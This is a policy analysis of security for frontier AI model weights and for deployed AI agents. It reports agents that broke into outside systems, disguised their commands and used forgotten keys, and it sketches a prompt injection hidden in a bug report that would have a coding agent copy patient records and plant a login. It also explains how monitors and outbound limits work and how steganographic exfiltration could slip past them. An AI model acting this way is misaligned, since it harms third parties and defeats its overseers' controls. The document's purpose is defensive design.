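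A voluntary policy can still lead to costly decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company, which announced the delay on 30 November, was postponing release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, in SecurityWeek, 2026) instead describes a delay to training of at least six weeks. The difference matters for security because a finished model is worth stealing even before its release. In both accounts, Anthropic itself decides when its safeguards are good enough.

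The other large developers have their own frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison here is with the versions published in 2025:

- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's scale directly. It recommended about SL2 for models that could greatly help attackers, SL3 for models that speed up AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. Like Anthropic now, it presented these as recommendations for the whole industry.
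- **OpenAI** rated models as High or Critical. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development as well.
- **Meta** promised to stop developing a model that crossed its critical threshold, and to protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
- **xAI** aimed to stop theft by a motivated non-state attacker, which leaves out governments.

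The five companies differ mainly on whether they aim to stop state attackers. xAI's goal excluded them, and the security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 excluded at least state programmes that specifically targeted the company. None of the five promised unconditionally to stop an SL5 attacker.

In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, that rating means protection has to begin while the model is still in development. But OpenAI's ratings are based on what a model can do and don't correspond to RAND's levels, so outsiders can't tell from the rating which attackers Astra's weights are protected against.

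*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve of these frameworks for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The graders scored each company on each criterion and supported each score with quotations.

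Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The graders acknowledge that scores are low partly because they compared a young field with older ones. Falling short of 54% is harder to excuse, since each practice needed to reach it is in a framework that some AI company has already published.

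The grades cover the companies' written frameworks, not their security, and a company could write a poor framework and guard its weights well, or the reverse. The graders also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they did so before Anthropic's rewrite. The wording problems they found are more useful to lawmakers than the ranking, because they make promises impossible for a regulator to enforce. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

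### What guarding weights buys when open models are close behind

The main objection to costly weight security is that open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months overall, and by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tasks. A spy who fails to steal a model can wait half a year and download one that is about as good. RAND partly agrees, since it sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

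Supporters reply that those months give defenders time to patch. That is true for a software company that can issue an update within days, but much less so for a water plant. The extra time also helps only if defenders get early access to the model, which weight security does nothing to ensure. The gap has been shrinking as well.

A short gap between frontier and open-weight models makes one part of the defender's job easier, because a theft that takes longer than the gap is hardly worth finishing. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. They estimate that their checks on these answers would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. By then an open-weight model would probably have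 caught up. They tested the checks on models with up to 30 billion weights, so the estimate for the larger model is a projection.

Another reply is that the four-month lag is an average, and a particular dangerous ability may have no open equivalent for much longer. Four months may also matter more than it sounds. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms have been multiplying effective computing power by about three each year, while the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these increase effective training compute about 15-fold a year, or roughly 2.5-fold in four months. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, the four-month increase would be about sixfold. The lead would matter most for the models that SL4 and SL5 are meant to protect.

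This reply holds only while open-weight developers have no model with the dangerous ability or decline to release one. Once someone publishes an equally capable model, the expensive protection on the closed one achieves little. RAND says a developer should decide whether to release weights by asking if the risks justify controlling access, but one developer's restraint does not bind another. A sensible rule would therefore require the highest levels only for models with abilities that no open model has, and would let a regulator lower the requirement once one does. The rule would also need good tests, because a developer that underestimates a model's abilities will protect it too weakly.

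A third reply is that an intruder may be after more than weights. He may also want what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if he has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights give him one model that is ready to use. Open-weight releases don't necessarily reveal such methods, so secrecy can preserve a lead even when the models are close.

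Securing a model's weights only partly protects the methods used to build it. Someone who gets the weights can learn some of those methods from them, but the methods also exist in code, documents and people's heads, and a valuable idea can leak in a conversation at a party. The 20 experts RAND consulted consistently put human spying at the top of their concerns. They also rated some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs.

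Protecting methods from the most capable states would require isolated offices, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and communication, which would burden researchers much more than securing a single file of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods. Some methods may not justify more, because rivals can discover them independently within weeks. Protecting secret methods is a good reason for developers to improve their security in general, but it does little to justify choosing SL5 over SL4 for weights.

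The objection is therefore strongest against requiring SL4 or SL5 for models that are already on sale and have close open equivalents. SL3 seems enough for those models, and it also helps protect the company's other secrets. The objection is much weaker for models well ahead of anything public, which developers often haven't released.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the copier sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model is good at whatever the questions covered and perhaps poor elsewhere. In extraction, the attacker uses many queries to work out some of the weights themselves. RAND lists these as separate attacks and notes that either can succeed even if a company's security is otherwise comprehensive.

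An attacker needs only a customer account for either of these attacks. The theft that Rinberg and colleagues studied also uses the model's answers, but the attacker must first control a server and is after the actual weights. Ordinary weight security can keep that attacker out, but it can't stop a customer from keeping the answers they pay for.

RAND's scale includes a few measures against copying a model through its outputs, such as a cap at SL3 on how many queries one set of credentials can make. A copier can get around the cap by opening more accounts. RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible these attacks were and how well the defences worked. A law could not simply forbid distillation, the technique involved, because it is also a normal way to make a cheaper model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it among the innovations that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek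 compete with far less computing power than its US rivals.

Thiergart and colleagues include outputs usable for distillation among the assets that SL5 should protect. Outsiders could not query a model on their isolated network. That works for a model the developer keeps to itself, but not for one it sells to millions of people. To protect a model it sells, the developer has to check who its customers are and detect groups of accounts that are harvesting answers.

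This also affects the argument about open models. If some of them are close behind closed models because their developers train on the closed models' answers, better control of outputs would widen the gap and make stolen weights more valuable. If they are close because their developers do equally good research, neither output controls nor weight security will hold them back for long.

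## Controls that keep weights from being copied

A model's weights exist in many copies. During training they are held in the memory of thousands of linked chips, and the developer regularly saves copies to storage. Staff load more copies to test, retrain and study the model, and the developer puts others on the servers that run it for customers. A thief needs only one copy, so strong protection around the training cluster achieves little if a researcher can download the weights from a test machine.

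### How the SL5 draft works

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, has controls for most of these places. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay, a set of additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of NIST's controls leave details for an organisation to fill in. One requires access control vestibules, which are small entry spaces with interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. The overlay specifies every entrance and exit of a protected area. A company that already follows the NIST catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add.

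The draft contains 43 controls in ten groups, but a company could meet all of them and still fall short of SL5. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare. The rest are left for later versions, which will build on the US Defense Department's requirements for classified data.

The draft lets the company decide which of its models count as "covered" and need SL5 protection, which actions need two people's approval, and how fast data may leave. The company's own security chief or site manager certifies the buildings. These choices are reasonable in a voluntary standard, but a regulator who copied the draft into law would let each company set several of its own requirements.

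The design consists of one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can join offices and data centres in different cities over encrypted lines. Each line has at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. This network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated areas with only the machines that have direct access to the weights. Training, retraining and answering queries take place in the enclaves, while most other research happens in the outer network.

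### Approved code and two-person approval

Training needs outside data, which can carry an attack into a network with no outside connection. An attacker might plant text that later makes the model sabotage research or help someone take its weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it with software, and have people review at least a sample of what the software flags. They acknowledge that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. The other controls therefore have to work even if some poisoned data gets through.

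Computers inside an enclave run only programs on an approved list, a policy called allow-by-exception. Staff test each program and sign it with a cryptographic key, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so nobody can write a command there and run it immediately. This blocks the simplest kind of theft, in which an intruder logs in with a stolen password and copies the weights. Researchers can still run unreviewed code in confined parts of the outer network, where the task force expects AI models to run many experiments.

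An attacker who controls the computer that assigns work to the AI chips may still be able to misuse approved code by running individually harmless operations in an order that copies data out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. A chip's built-in software could check the order of operations, but the manufacturer would have to add that feature. A developer could instead merge many small operations into one large block and verify that block, which needs no help from the manufacturer but makes the software more complicated.

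Signed code does little against an employee who is allowed to handle the weights. For the most sensitive operations, such as using the keys that decrypt a model, the draft requires approval from two people, including at least one custodian from the most heavily vetted group of staff. The company can enforce this by splitting a key between them, so that neither part works alone. A spy then has to recruit or deceive two employees instead of one. The two could still collude, so NIST suggests rotating the duty to make that harder. It also tells organisations to consider emergencies that leave no time to find a second person.

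### Encryption while the model is running

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a chip has to work on decrypted weights to run a model. An AI chip normally takes its instructions from a host computer. If the host can also read the chip's memory, an intruder who takes over the host may be able to read the weights.

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to keep the decrypted data out of an intruder's reach. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want, the process has four steps:

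1. The chip proves its identity, and which built-in software it is running, with a signature from a key that the manufacturer put inside it. This is called attestation.
2. The system that holds the weights checks the signature and sends them in encrypted form.
3. The chip shuts the host out of the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts whatever has to leave before it lets the host back in.

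The chips also encrypt what they send each other, because a large model runs on many chips at once and someone could tap the links between them.

Current chips offer only part of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking both depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, according to the draft. SL5 would have the AI chip control both. Manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, such as opening the hardware to read its data. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC removes the need to trust the host's processor, which suggests that the first gap can be closed. But manufacturers have to include such features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them today will wait years for the chips.

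These features also protect the weights only from people and programs outside the enclave. Confirming that the chip is genuine would not stop an approved program from sending too much data out.

### Staff, suppliers and buildings

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels by how much access it gives to covered models and the systems that protect them. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on their work after they leave. Only fifth-level staff may enter protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always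 be present.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A private company can use only records it may lawfully access, and a recruit prepared by a foreign intelligence service might well pass. Companies may need government help with vetting, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The task force has also not settled how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or how much staff monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws.

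Attackers can also compromise chips through suppliers. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses every other control, including the attestation that is supposed to prove the chip is genuine. The draft calls for lists of approved manufacturers, security terms that also bind subcontractors, and physical inspection of critical parts, such as by X-ray. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the company would test a sample to check that they reject unsigned code and prevent the host from accessing their memory. Sampling would probably catch a design that doesn't work as advertised, but could easily miss a few altered chips in a large order. The US government runs a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract.

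The buildings follow the rules for rooms in which US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, no wireless devices, alarms on every way in, and walls that muffle speech. They also need shielding, because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a well-equipped spy can use to recover information. Racks that hold covered models get a second shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, and weaker shielding would presumably be cheaper.

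### The outbound limit

Frontier model weights are much larger than most secrets, so they take a long time to copy over a slow connection. An outbound limit uses this by capping how much data can leave an enclave in a given time. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder has taken control of the software undetected. They give no figure and leave each company to choose one that suits its models and the attackers it faces.

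The time a thief needs is simple to calculate:

time to copy = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (compression × rate)

Parameters here are the weights, and compression is 1 if the thief sends the file uncompressed. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8.4 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 million bits per second (1 Mbit/s) would take 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary text could leave under the same limit, at about 32 bits per token.

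| Outbound limit | Time to copy the model | Tokens per second that could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 14 minutes | About 310 million |
| 1 Mbit/s | 97 days | About 31,000 |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.7 years | About 3,100 |

Compression shortens these times. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model could halve them by rounding each weight to 4 bits, so a company should assume some compression when it sets the limit. The company also has to count every route by which data can leave. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A thief could also copy the model in under ten days through ten enclaves that each hold it and allow 1 Mbit/s of outbound traffic.

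Backups can defeat the limit. A thief might copy an encrypted backup from storage outside the enclave and then need only the key. A typical key is 256 bits long and would pass through even the 100 kbit/s limit in about 3 milliseconds.

A slow leak also helps the defender only if someone finds it in time. Anthropic did not discover until August that its agents had broken into outside systems in January. The evidence was in test logs that nobody was watching closely, and an enclave should have much better monitoring, but 97 days is still not a comfortable margin for a company that took that long to find the break-ins.

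The limit looks practical for a model that a company uses only in its own research. The draft suggests ways to stay under it, such as discarding the model's written reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer. The model could also send out a short plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave could write the code.

A commercial service is much harder to keep under the cap. If it sends a million tokens a second at 32 bits each, it needs 32 Mbit/s, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the whole 1.05-trillion-parameter model in about three days. Under the 100 kbit/s limit, the service could send only about 3,100 tokens a second, enough for some 60 customers receiving 50 tokens a second each. No single cap would both allow a popular service to run and make theft take years. The draft states that its limit assumes the model is much larger than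 the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and it calls for other controls where that assumption doesn't hold.

### Checking the answers

If large amounts of text have to leave the server, a developer can try to make sure that the text is only what the model would have written without tampering. Otherwise, an intruder on the server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, which is a form of steganography. The intruder might make the model write "large" for a 1 and "big" for a 0, while an accomplice poses as a customer and collects the answers. Filters that look for odd text would miss this because both words read naturally.

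Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a check based on how language models generate text. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a pseudorandom number generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, text and seed, the pick is nearly always the same. The developer therefore logs the seed with each answer, and a separate, trusted server later repeats the calculation. If the seed should have produced "big" and the customer received "large", either something has interfered with the output or there is a bug.

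Repeating the computation doesn't always produce the same tokens. Chips add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are, and the resulting rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the team's experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary this way. The check has to accept either token at these points, so a careful thief can hide at most one bit of data at each, and none elsewhere. Without a check, each token could carry about 16 bits.

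The team ran 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations through four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, generating up to 500 tokens for each prompt. It then calculated the most data that any attacker could hide in tokens the check would accept, rather than staging a theft. This is a good way to test a defence because the result doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method. For the largest model, the maximum was less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send, which is the basis for the team's estimate of a 200-fold slowdown.

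A thief who could use all 16 bits of every token from the service above would need about six days to copy the model. The three-day figure assumed 32 bits per token, the space a token takes up as plain text. If the result from the 30-billion-parameter model held for one 35 times larger, the check would increase the time from six days to about 3.3 years.

Checking takes fairly little compute because the trusted server already has the complete answer and can process it in one pass, which typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer did. The server can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. However, sampling detects theft only after some data has left. To stop the data from leaving, the developer would have to hold each answer until it passed the check,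 which would delay responses to customers.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. The false-alarm rate is under 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its introduction. At a million tokens a second, the first rate could mean nearly 10,000 false alarms every second, and the second would mean 100. Staff could not investigate even 100 a second individually, so the developer would have to add up suspicious tokens by customer, server or period. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open how to do this, because it depends on how the thief spreads the data.

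Commercial services may also be noisier than the test set-up. When the team sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a small Llama model on the team's own machines. This was a single prompt, but more noise gives a thief more places to hide data. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give the thief more tokens to choose from.

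The guarantee also requires that the intruder cannot alter the logs, choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check, and that he has no other route out, such as a code based on the timing of the answers. The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, which must also be guarded. Its outbound limit can be very tight, though, because it only has to report whether an answer passed.

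Output checking is therefore promising, but it should be tested on a frontier-sized model under real customer traffic before it becomes a legal requirement. Rinberg and colleagues recommend it as one defence alongside outbound limits, identity checks on customers and tighter control of developers' access.

### What the controls cost

Much of the burden of these controls is lost research time. Researchers used to changing a program and running it on the model within minutes would have to test it and get it signed first. They would also lose internet access on the machines they use for covered models and need a second person for some operations. The task force allows quick experiments outside the enclaves, but studying a model's internal workings requires direct access to the weights and has to happen inside. That includes some safety research, which a badly designed rule could slow down as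 much as any other work.

A data transfer limit low enough to prevent theft of the weights may make it impossible to train a model across several sites, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange updates that can be about as large as the model itself. The draft confines each enclave to one site and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Any data above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery a day, but they call the idea speculative and list the problem among their main open questions. The rule would most affect developers that can't get enough electricity at one site.

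None of these sources estimates the cost of SL5. In an estimate unrelated to security, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. As a rough guide, if shielding and inspections delayed such a site by three months, and the cost were proportional to the length of the delay, the delay alone would cost about $125 million. This is a strong reason to announce building requirements early.

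### What a minimum standard could demand now

Companies can already adopt several of these controls, while others need new chips, more research or the government's help:

| Control | Possible now | Needs new hardware or research | Needs government help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code | Signed programs; no interactive coding near the weights | Protection against composition attacks | |
| Two-person approval | Split keys for moving or decrypting weights | | |
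| Confidential computing | The partial protection in current chips | Isolation that the AI chip controls; resistance to physical attack | |
| Vetting | Background checks, interviews, monitoring | | Access to official records; perhaps new legal powers |
| Supply chain | Approved suppliers; tests on samples | | Access to trusted chip factories |
| Buildings | Guarded entrances; shielding in new sites | | Perhaps official accreditation |
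| Outbound limit | Models in internal use | Output checking for large services | |

A minimum standard could start with a list of every copy of a frontier model's weights, including backups and test copies, and of every key that decrypts them. Machines that hold decrypted weights would run only signed programs. Two people would have to approve any copying, moving or decrypting of a model. These measures need no new technology, and they would block easy ways for attackers to bypass more expensive defences.

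The standard should also include a limit on outbound data for unreleased models. RAND's scale puts hardware limits at SL4, a level above what seems reasonable for every frontier developer today, but this control adds little burden when few people use the model. Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic already limits outbound data. The law could require that copying the model through all permitted exits take several times longer than the company needs to detect a leak. A fixed speed limit would soon be wrong as models grow and compression improves. A regulator could set the calculation method and the assumed compression, then have testers try to send out a dummy file.

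The equivalent duty for models already on sale is weaker. Developers could log the seed, input and output of each answer in records that the serving machines can't alter, and check a sample. The logs would contain customers' conversations, so the law would have to limit who may read them and how long the company keeps them. If the checks work at full scale, regulators could make them compulsory later.

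An air gap and shielded racks would be excessive as a minimum requirement, but preparing for them is slow and should start early. A law could require developers to specify the missing security features in their chip orders now, and to design new data centres so that they can add shielding later.

Developers can't arrange the government's part themselves. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that houses the task force, expects to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nevo wants a national programme. Congress or the administration would have to decide whether AI companies' staff may undergo official vetting and whether their chips may come from trusted factories. Until they do, a law requiring full SL5 would penalise companies for lacking things only the state can provide.

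## Minimum security for running agents

A security baseline for agents would limit what each agent can access and ensure that someone can monitor and stop it. Protecting model weights from theft is not enough alone, because the harm in the incidents of 2026 came from what agents did to other people's computers.

The baseline would apply to both developers and their customers. Developers run thousands of agents in training and testing, often without the safeguards of the public version. Customers run fewer agents and keep the safeguards on, but connect them to real accounts and data. For developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, offers ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. For customers, the fullest advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*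 (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its Five Eyes intelligence partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Both documents are voluntary and address the organisations that run agents, so a legal baseline would also need tests for an outside auditor to carry out.

### An inventory and separate identities

An organisation can't control an agent it doesn't know about. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), employees can start agents themselves, and suppliers can build them into other software, often without telling the customer. The baseline would therefore start with an inventory of every agent, its owner, its tools and its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing this inventory with the agents actually running, and refusing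 access to any agent not on it. A developer that launches tens of thousands of agents would need software to register each one as it starts.

To test the inventory, an auditor would compile a second list from independent sources, such as network traffic and records of issued credentials. If ten of the 50 agents on that list are missing from the inventory, the inventory probably misses at least a fifth of all agents, since some may appear in neither. An inventory is meant to catch agents that have no owner, which all the other controls could miss.

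Each agent also needs its own identity. NIST's August post *Back to the Future* describes a common shortcut in which people give an agent their own password or run it on a laptop under their own account. The agent's actions are then recorded as that person's. NIST wants each agent to have a unique identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Existing standards do part of this. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth lets a person delegate limited access without sharing a password.

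Industry largely agrees that agents should have unique, verifiable credentials that an organisation can revoke at machine speed. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a survey of comments sent to NIST, found support for this from companies such as Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson. These companies regard NIST's digital identity guidelines as the right foundation, but incomplete for agents.

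An auditor could pick actions from the logs at random and ask the organisation to name the agent that took each one and the person responsible for that agent. The auditor would then have one agent's identity revoked and check that the agent loses access everywhere while the others keep working. Separate identities address impersonation and untraceable actions, but they do not stop a genuine agent from misusing its own access.

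### Short-lived credentials with little authority

An agent's credentials should expire quickly and allow only what the task needs. Many agents use long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys readable in settings files and logs. A key that leaks at a random point in its lifetime remains usable for half that lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year key and 30 minutes for a one-hour key. Some newer credentials require proof that the holder has the agent's own cryptographic key, so a copied credential is useless by itself.

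Giving an agent more authority than it needs lets a small failure spread. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted agent took these actions. Security specialists call an agent in this position a "confused deputy".

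*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to determine the least authority an agent needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. A practical answer is to start with read access for one task and make the agent request anything more. Software outside the model should decide on each request. The Five Eyes agencies advise against checking permissions only at start-up, and would forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

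They would also require human approval for actions that could do great damage or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, would decide which actions those are. NIST warns against asking too often, because people who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. Requiring approval for every step could therefore easily be less safe than requiring it for only a few.

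For this measure, the auditor would compare the permissions an agent holds with those it used over the past month, and ask for a reason to keep any it didn't use. The auditor would also attempt a forbidden action with the agent's own credentials, then try again with an expired credential. The auditor should also search for forgotten keys the agent can reach, since agents sometimes find and use them, and the permissions in the register don't cover the access these keys give.

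### Outbound access by approved list

Under an allow-by-exception rule, an agent could contact only the outside addresses on an approved list. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US agencies want this traffic to pass through a monitored gateway. These network limits address attacks on outsiders and data leaks. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which an organisation discards after each task so that nothing an agent leaves there survives.

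To audit an agent's environment before a run, a tester inside it tries to contact an unlisted address that the tester controls. The environment passes if the connection fails and the attempt raises an alert. This check takes minutes and would probably have caught the set-up error behind Anthropic's cases.

The same check might have missed the problem at OpenAI, whose agents misused an internal server. An auditor therefore has to treat every approved service as part of the boundary and test it as thoroughly as the gateway.

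The rule would also be a nuisance, because coding agents need software libraries and documentation, and somebody has to keep the list up to date. An agent that does research on the open web can't work from a short list. Under Meserole's advice, such an agent should have no access to private data.

### Logs and live monitoring

The log should record every action, the credential the agent used and any human approval. The software running the agent would write the log to a separate system where the agent has no write access. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry causes a mismatch that reveals the tampering.

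The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with permission to install updates and write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

An auditor would use the agent's credentials to try to alter a marked entry, then compare a sample of the log with the gateway's records to find missing entries. This measure addresses misconduct that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. Because agents sometimes disguise their commands, the log has to show what the computer executed as well as what the agent reported.

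Somebody still has to read agents' logs, which the Five Eyes agencies acknowledge are long, repetitive and hard to search. Live monitoring is meant to catch misconduct while there is time to prevent harm. The agencies recommend several independent monitors that compare an agent's own reports with system logs. Their US members also suggest canaries, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These are decoys, such as a file that no agent has any reason to open, so any use of one suggests an agent is acting outside its limits.

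To test the monitors, an auditor could stage harmless violations without warning and time the response. Monitors that catch only 90% of them would have about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a perfect score on 30 is fairly good evidence of a higher rate. But this is evidence only about violations like those staged, so the auditor should also replay past incidents, including those at other companies.

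### A tested way to stop

An organisation needs to be able to end an agent's processes, revoke its credentials and cut its network access without the agent's cooperation. It also needs to be able to stop any other agents the agent has started and cancel any jobs it has scheduled. The US agencies recommend policies for shutting an agent down when it acts in unintended ways, when controls fail, or when monitors stop working or show signs of tampering. Under such a policy, an agent would have to stop if its monitoring failed, even if it had done nothing wrong.

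The audit is an unannounced drill, timed from the first alert until the last agent stops. An hour looks like a reasonable upper limit for developers, since AISI stopped all its runs within that time and the attack on Hugging Face spread within hours. Customers may also need to undo what an agent has done. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that staff can restore a system to a known good state.

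The ability to stop a run only helps if someone uses it, and nobody did after OpenAI's alert of 27 June. The rule should therefore require that certain alerts end a run automatically and that a senior manager justify restarting it.

Monitors, logs, approved lists and shutdown mechanisms should be tested before agents resume. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies advise this. Such a check might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began days after OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.

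### A coding agent at a hospital supplier

Suppose a company supplies appointment software to 40 hospitals and uses a coding agent to fix bugs. An engineer set up the agent on her laptop in an afternoon, taking the shortcuts that NIST describes.

| | Before the baseline | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Only the engineer knows about the agent | On the register, with a named owner |
| Identity | The engineer's account | Its own account, linked to hers |
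| Credential | A one-year key in a settings file | A new one-hour credential for each task |
| Source code | Can change all 60 repositories | Can read one repository and propose changes to it |
| Patient records | Can open the support database | No access; works with made-up records |
| Updates to hospitals | Can send them | Cannot send them; a person reviews each change first |
| Network | The whole internet | The model provider, the code host and a store of approved libraries |
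| Logs | On the laptop, where the agent can edit them | On a separate server that it can't write to |
| Monitoring | None | Alerts for refused requests and use of decoy records |
| Stopping | The engineer closes the laptop, if she notices | Staff on duty can revoke its access; regular drills |

Suppose somebody sends in a bug report with a hidden instruction to copy patient records and add a secret login to the software. Before the baseline, the agent could do both, and the altered software could reach all 40 hospitals. With the baseline in place, the agent has no records to copy and can only propose adding the login, which a colleague has to approve.

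The colleague might still miss it, particularly if the agent proposes dozens of changes a day. The baseline also slows the company down, because setting up the agent now takes days and each new library needs approval. That may be a heavy burden for a small supplier. But a rule that covered only agents inside hospitals might not apply to this one, even though hospitals install the code it writes.

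### Where the official standards stand

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. An analysis on Mondaq describes three strands: industry-led standards, open protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative mainly coordinates, and separate projects have to supply the detailed requirements. Some of these projects have changed names because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

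The identity project has made the most progress. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it on 27 October with ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it may do should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, but it still plans a practice guide with worked examples. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, lists it as soliciting comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

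The concept paper left out agents from untrusted outside sources, though NIST may address them later. An agent of that kind broke into Hugging Face. The project will therefore help companies control their own agents well before it helps them recognise outside agents.

The control sets are further behind. NIST is writing overlays to its SP 800-53 catalogue, the method the SL5 Task Force used for model weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five, including one for single agents, one for groups of agents and one for AI developers. NIST proposed the project in August 2025, and by early December 2026 it had released only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. The agent overlays would matter a great deal to a regulator, because many organisations already follow the catalogue and auditors know how to check its controls.

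Critics have complained about the pace, and PYMNTS quotes one who dismissed the February initiative as "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening". NIST has partly answered them with the October practices and principles. It also plans to revise its guidance on incident response and log management, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

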